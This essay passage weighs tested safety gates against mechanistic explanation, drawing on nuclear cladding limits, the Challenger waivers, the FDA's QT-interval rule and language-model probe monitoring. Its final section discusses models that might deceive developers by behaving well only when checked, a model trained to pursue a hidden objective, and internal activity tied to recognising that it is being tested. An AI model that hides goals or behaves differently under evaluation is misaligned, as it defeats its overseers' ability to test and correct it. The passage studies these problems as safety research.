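The gate's alarms can also reveal a change. When attacks are rare, the share of requests that a probe flags is close to its false alarm rate. A probe set to a 1 per cent rate should flag about 3 requests in 300. If the rate had risen to 15 per cent, it would flag about 45. No alarms in 300 requests should also prompt a check, because a probe still working as intended would have only about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none.

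How much retesting is needed depends on what engineers know about the change. The NRC's draft guide allows a shorter set of tests for a new cladding alloy if, among other conditions, the amount of each alloying element is within 25 per cent of the limits for an alloy already tested. Otherwise the manufacturer must also test cladding that has been in a reactor. The NRC can make this distinction because its experiments found that composition has little effect on this kind of embrittlement. Language model developers have no comparable rule, so they should test a probe again after every update. Running 1,000 stored requests through a model takes little compute.

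The stored requests can become outdated too. Shire and Kim cite another study in which re-setting the threshold restored the false alarm rate only if the harmless requests came from the same population as the original ones. If users start asking for different things, developers need to collect new examples.

Until the new test is complete, a pass from the gate should not count as evidence of safety. For a language model, the simplest solution is to keep the old version running until the probe has passed its test on the new one. If the update cannot wait, a slower classifier can check every request in the meantime. For the shuttle, the equivalent would have been to wait for warmer weather. The NRC could not easily shut down every reactor over a finding whose practical effect was still uncertain, so it looked for other safety margins and checked them plant by plant.

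Suspending a gate's authority is useful only if the suspension holds under pressure. In July 1985, NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of seal erosion in the boosters, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. Organisations can make such waivers harder by deciding in advance which test result will restore the gate's authority, and by giving that decision to someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

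## What an explanation of the failure adds

Engineers can measure how often a gate is wrong without knowing why the hazard occurs. Doctors and philosophers of medicine have long argued over whether this measurement is enough, and AI researchers are now having a similar argument. Drug safety is a useful test case because regulators set a threshold on a heart signal in 2005, and researchers have since learned more about when crossing it is dangerous.

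### The 10-millisecond rule

A heart muscle cell has to reset electrically before it can beat again. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG) shows how long the ventricles take to activate and reset, usually around 400 milliseconds. The cells reset largely by letting potassium flow out through a pore called the hERG channel. A drug that blocks this channel slows the reset and lengthens the QT interval. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) explains that a cell that resets slowly can fire again too early, and that the extra beat can trigger torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal rhythm.

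*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers withdrew at least four drugs between 1997 and 2001 because of this rhythm, including the hay fever drug terfenadine. Researchers later found that all four blocked the hERG channel. In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common standards, issued two guidelines. One covers laboratory and animal tests, including a test for hERG block. The other covers ECGs in people, mainly through the "thorough QT study". The regulators therefore knew part of the mechanism when they set the threshold, but not enough to tell which of the drugs that lengthen the QT interval were harmless.

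The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) gives the current form of the rule. Investigators compare the drug with a placebo, usually in healthy volunteers, and find the time after dosing when the average interval on the drug most exceeds the average on placebo. The drug passes if the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for that difference is below 10 milliseconds.

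Suppose the largest difference is 6 milliseconds. If its standard error is 2 milliseconds, the upper limit is 6 + (1.645 × 2) = 9.3 milliseconds, and the drug passes. If the standard error is 3 milliseconds, the limit is 10.9 and the drug fails, although its average effect is the same. As with a reactor's ratio limit, less precise evidence makes the test harder to pass.

Careless measurements could hide a real effect, so investigators normally also give a drug known to lengthen the interval. If they cannot detect that drug's effect, a negative result for the new drug is weak evidence that it does not lengthen the interval.

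The interval also shortens as the heart speeds up, so investigators have to correct for heart rate, and the result depends on the formula they use. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, while Fridericia's uses the cube root. If a harmless drug raises the heart rate from 60 to 90 beats a minute and the measured interval falls from 389 to 340 milliseconds, Fridericia's formula gives 389 both times, but Bazett's gives 389 and then 416, a false increase of 27 milliseconds. The FDA now considers Bazett's formula inferior for adults and no longer expects companies to use it routinely.

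The study is meant to show whether investigators need more data, so a drug that crosses the threshold can still reach the market. If the average increase at the normal dose is under 20 milliseconds, they take more ECGs in the later trials and look for individual patients whose interval exceeds 500 milliseconds or grows by more than 60.

### The cost in abandoned drugs

Iwan and colleagues report that regulators and companies withdrew no new drugs for this reason between 2005 and at least 2021. That is a strong record, although nobody knows how many of the drugs that companies dropped would have harmed patients. Li, Ridder and colleagues (2018) write in *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* that the guidelines unintentionally excluded many drugs that may have posed no real risk. Iwan and colleagues cite an early estimate that companies abandoned up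 to 60 per cent of new compounds that tested positive for hERG block, but they know of no formal study of how many of these were safe.

The error rates suggest that the number could be large. Laboratories express hERG risk as a safety margin, which is the ratio of the concentration that blocks half the current to the free concentration in a patient's blood. A drug with a small margin counts as risky. Strauss, Wu and colleagues (2021) give error rates for several thresholds in *Translational Models and Tools to Reduce Clinical Trials*, from a study of 28 drugs at 13 sites. They consider 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the share of drugs that can cause torsade de pointes, and the last column of the table uses that figure.

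| Drug counts as risky if its margin is below | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| 50 | 83% | 39% | 19% |
| 100 | 90% | 63% | 14% |
| 300 | 98% | 67% | 14% |

At every threshold, at least four in five alarms would be false. Strauss and colleagues expect standard laboratory methods to improve these figures, and 28 drugs are too few to estimate them precisely. But no threshold on this signal could separate a dangerous hERG blocker from a harmless one with the same margin.

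### Why a longer interval can be harmless

Verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure, is a potent hERG blocker but does not cause torsade de pointes. A slow reset alone does not produce the extra beat, because calcium or sodium also has to flow into the cell to trigger it. Verapamil also blocks the calcium current, which removes part of the trigger. Ranolazine, a drug for chest pain, similarly blocks a sodium current.

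By contrast, d-sotalol mainly blocks the hERG channel. In a trial in patients with weak hearts after a heart attack, 5.0 per cent of those on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1 per cent of those on placebo. Lane and Tinker note that the investigators presumed that abnormal rhythms caused the extra deaths but did not firmly establish this.

This account also led researchers to a more specific signal in the same ECG. *Integrating drug effects on individual cardiac ionic currents and cardiac action potentials* (Johannesen, Abi-Gerges and colleagues, 2025) reports that two drugs that act mainly on hERG lengthen the early part of the reset, while ranolazine and verapamil do not. The whole QT interval combines the early and late parts, so it does not show this difference.

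### Testing several channels

In 2013, regulators, companies and academics began an initiative called CiPA (Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay) to base the risk assessment on several channels. Laboratory staff measure how strongly a drug blocks each current and enter the results into a computer model of a human heart cell. The model calculates the net charge that flows during a beat, and a low value means high risk.

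Li and colleagues tested the method on drugs they had not used to develop it. Experts first sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk. The researchers used 12 to build the score and set two thresholds, then applied the score and thresholds unchanged to the other 16. They did this with two sets of laboratory data, one from manual measurements and one partly from automated equipment.

| What the score had to separate | AUROC, manual data | AUROC, partly automated data |
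|---|---|---|
| High and intermediate risk from low risk | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| High risk from intermediate and low risk | 1.00 | 0.94 |

These are good results, but they come from only 16 drugs. The researchers' error ranges cover variation in the laboratory measurements, but not the chance that a different 16 drugs would have been harder to classify. Some drugs also changed category depending on which data set the researchers used. The score put metoprolol, a low-risk drug, in the intermediate group with the manual data but classified it correctly with the other data set. The two laboratories had measured different amounts of sodium block.

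The simulated cell's nearest equivalent to the QT interval is the duration of its electrical pulse. Across all 28 drugs, the new score separated low-risk drugs from the rest better than pulse duration did, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.97 on the two data sets, against 0.84 and 0.85. Pulse duration was better at identifying high-risk drugs on one of the data sets, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.92. The new score's advantage was mainly in clearing safe drugs, which the old gate did poorly.

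Another group tried to repeat the method with a different cell model. *Validation of in silico biomarkers for drug screening through ordinal logistic regression* reports lower accuracy, and on one data set high scores went with high risk instead of low risk. The score therefore depends on both the cell model and the laboratory procedure.

The model may also be more complicated than the task requires. Mistry (2018), in *Complex versus simple models*, tested a formula that adds the percentage block of each current that resets the cell and subtracts the percentage block of each current that excites it. A drug that blocks 40 per cent of the hERG current and nothing else scores 40. One that also blocks 25 per cent of a sodium current and 15 per cent of the calcium current scores 0. The formula matched two detailed heart models on two data sets and beat them on a third. Li and colleagues found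 the formula less accurate than their own score, but *Assessing drug safety by identifying the axis of arrhythmia in cardiomyocyte electrophysiology* reports that the two classify the 16 validation drugs equally well. If so, most of the benefit comes from knowing which currents oppose each other rather than from simulating the cell in detail.

### A prediction that failed

Knowing the mechanism did not make every prediction right. FDA researchers reasoned that blocking an inward current should shorten a QT interval that a hERG blocker has lengthened, and they tested this in a clinical trial. Lidocaine and mexiletine, which block a sodium current, shortened the interval as predicted. Diltiazem, which they had chosen to block the calcium current, did not.

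Johannesen and colleagues remeasured diltiazem's potency under more realistic conditions. The earlier laboratory had used barium instead of calcium to carry the current, which can change how a drug acts on the channel. Diltiazem was 59 times as potent on the calcium channel as on hERG in the old data, but only 7 times in the new data. Johannesen and colleagues conclude that diltiazem failed because it also blocked hERG at the doses in the trial.

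Going by their own figures, the drug may instead have done too little to either channel. On a simple dose-response curve, the old data imply that the drug levels in the volunteers' blood blocked about a third of the calcium current, while the new data imply about 4 per cent. In both accounts the general theory survives and the laboratory measurement was wrong, but it took a trial in people to reveal the error.

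### What regulators accept now

The FDA's October 2026 guidance keeps the 10-millisecond threshold but lets mechanistic evidence change which tests are required. Antibodies and large targeted proteins normally need no thorough QT study, because they are unlikely to reach the places where drugs bind inside the hERG channel. For drugs that need human data, low-risk results in both the hERG and animal tests can sometimes take the place of the check that uses a known QT-lengthening drug.

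Some drugs, such as many cancer treatments, are too toxic for a standard study in healthy volunteers. For these, a company can sometimes combine the laboratory, animal and patient evidence to argue that the risk is low even when the upper limit is 10 milliseconds or more. The guidance is not binding and gives no formula for this judgement.

Companies may also submit results from risk models like CiPA's, but only alongside other evidence. Regulators require a model's developers to disclose the algorithm, state which drugs it applies to, and validate it on drugs they did not use to build it. The developers must also explain how the model's inputs relate to the mechanism of the dangerous rhythm.

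### Is a tested signal enough?

The argument for relying on tests alone begins with the premise that people can measure whether something works without knowing how it works. The philosopher Alex London defended this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. London argues that a general demand for explainable AI in medicine would hold AI to a standard that medicine itself does not meet, and could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

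A critic can argue that a measured error rate applies only to the use that people tested. In the 1990s, researchers trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk. The researchers then decided against using a more accurate neural network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

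London's own recommendation would also rule out that use. He wants regulators to restrict each system to its validated tasks, and nobody had validated the pneumonia programs for sending patients home. But someone has to notice that the new task is different, and in this case the researchers noticed because they could read the rule.

The next premise is that explanations are often wrong, so a trial should outweigh them. The philosopher Jeremy Howick gives the example of heart drugs that suppressed extra beats. Doctors had trusted the plausible mechanism behind the drugs, and only a randomised trial showed that they increased deaths.

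Bennett Holman, another philosopher, objects that Howick leaves out how doctors came to accept the mechanism, an objection Leefmann (2021) sets out in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* Bernard Lown, a leading cardiologist who believed that extra beats could cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and drug companies then held a conference on whether studies had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. Its chair, who had industry support, steered discussion away from the doubts, and the FDA accepted extra beats as the measure. Companies later published the same favourable studies several times and paid for seminars for doctors.

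On this account, commercial pressure made a disputed theory look settled, so the case is poor evidence against relying on well-supported mechanisms. Leefmann accepts Holman's history for the sake of argument, without checking it independently.

Even if Holman is right, Howick still has a point, because even the disputed theory needed a trial to refute it. But the history also weakens a simple preference for tests. The companies had tested their drugs and correctly found that they suppressed extra heartbeats. They had measured the wrong outcome, and choosing the right one requires some idea of how the harm occurs.

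The QT rule shows a drawback of the argument's conclusion that people should demand good tests and treat explanations as optional. The rule's tests were sensitive, but without the account of opposing currents, companies had little basis for rescuing a safe drug that failed those tests.

### Uses beyond a better score

An explanation can show where a signal is likely to stop working. Once engineers knew that hydrogen makes fuel cladding brittle, they could see that a limit based on new cladding would not protect old cladding. Knowing the mechanism can also show that a test is unnecessary, as with the FDA's exemption for antibodies.

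An explanation can also point to dangerous conditions that nobody has tested. Lane and Tinker describe "repolarization reserve", which means that when a drug weakens one of the currents that reset the cell, others can partly compensate. A drug may therefore look safe in healthy volunteers but be dangerous in a patient who takes a second QT-lengthening drug or clears the first one slowly. The FDA asks companies to estimate the highest blood level a patient could reach through such factors, including kidney or liver disease, and to judge the drug at that level.

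Finally, people who know the mechanism have options besides stopping the drug. Doctors can reduce the dose or monitor the patient's blood salts. Chemists can try to redesign the molecule to remove features that hERG blockers often share, such as a positively charged nitrogen atom. In healthy volunteers, mexiletine shortened the QT interval after an hERG blocker had lengthened it. This supports the mechanism but does not show that combining the two drugs prevents deaths.

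### The dispute over interpretability

AI researchers disagree about whether they can get such explanations for language models, and whether they need them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that developers need interpretability before models become much more powerful. A model might deceive its developers, and behavioural tests could miss this if the model behaves well whenever it is being checked. Amodei wants something like a medical scan that would find such problems by examining the model's internals, and sets a goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027.

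That goal is a forecast, but Anthropic has tested a smaller version of the idea. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment shows that such access can help, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

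Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the mechanistic programme a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think a model with billions of interacting parts may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand. They also point to the programme's weak record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how one model answered multiple-choice questions, and their explanation only partly held when they changed the task slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across the whole network, which people can measure and adjust without tracing each part.

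Their first argument is strong against the hope of a complete explanation but weaker against Amodei's goal, because a partial explanation could be enough to detect many faults. The field's record is better evidence, but the field is young, and failures on early models do not show that later methods will fail too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has moved towards judging methods by their results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues explain the change and recommend choosing practical tasks with measurable outcomes, trying the simplest method first, and using a more complicated one only if it does better.

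The team had already compared sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often name, with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful requests. The probes did better on new kinds of data. In this direct test, the more explainable signal did not make a better gate, but the result covers one family of tools and one kind of task.

Other practical tests have gone better for interpretability. Anthropic's researchers found activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correlated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed this activity, bad behaviour became more common in some tests. An ordinary alarm could not have shown this effect, because the researchers had to change the model's internal state to find it.

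In the same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that two explanations can predict the same behaviour in every available test but different behaviour in a new situation, and that a detailed account of the mechanism is the best way to tell them apart. His main evidence comes from small models that researchers trained to have few internal connections, which makes their workings easier to trace.

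Experiments on activation probes in 2026 partly support the pragmatic side. Schwarz made probes much more accurate by training them on matched pairs, without tracing the language model's computations. He did need to know that the probes were responding largely to a request's topic, which partly explains the signal but not the model.

Gao's claim about new situations is harder to test. Researchers would have to use a mechanistic account to predict where a gate will fail, record the prediction, and compare it with predictions from people who had only the gate's test results.
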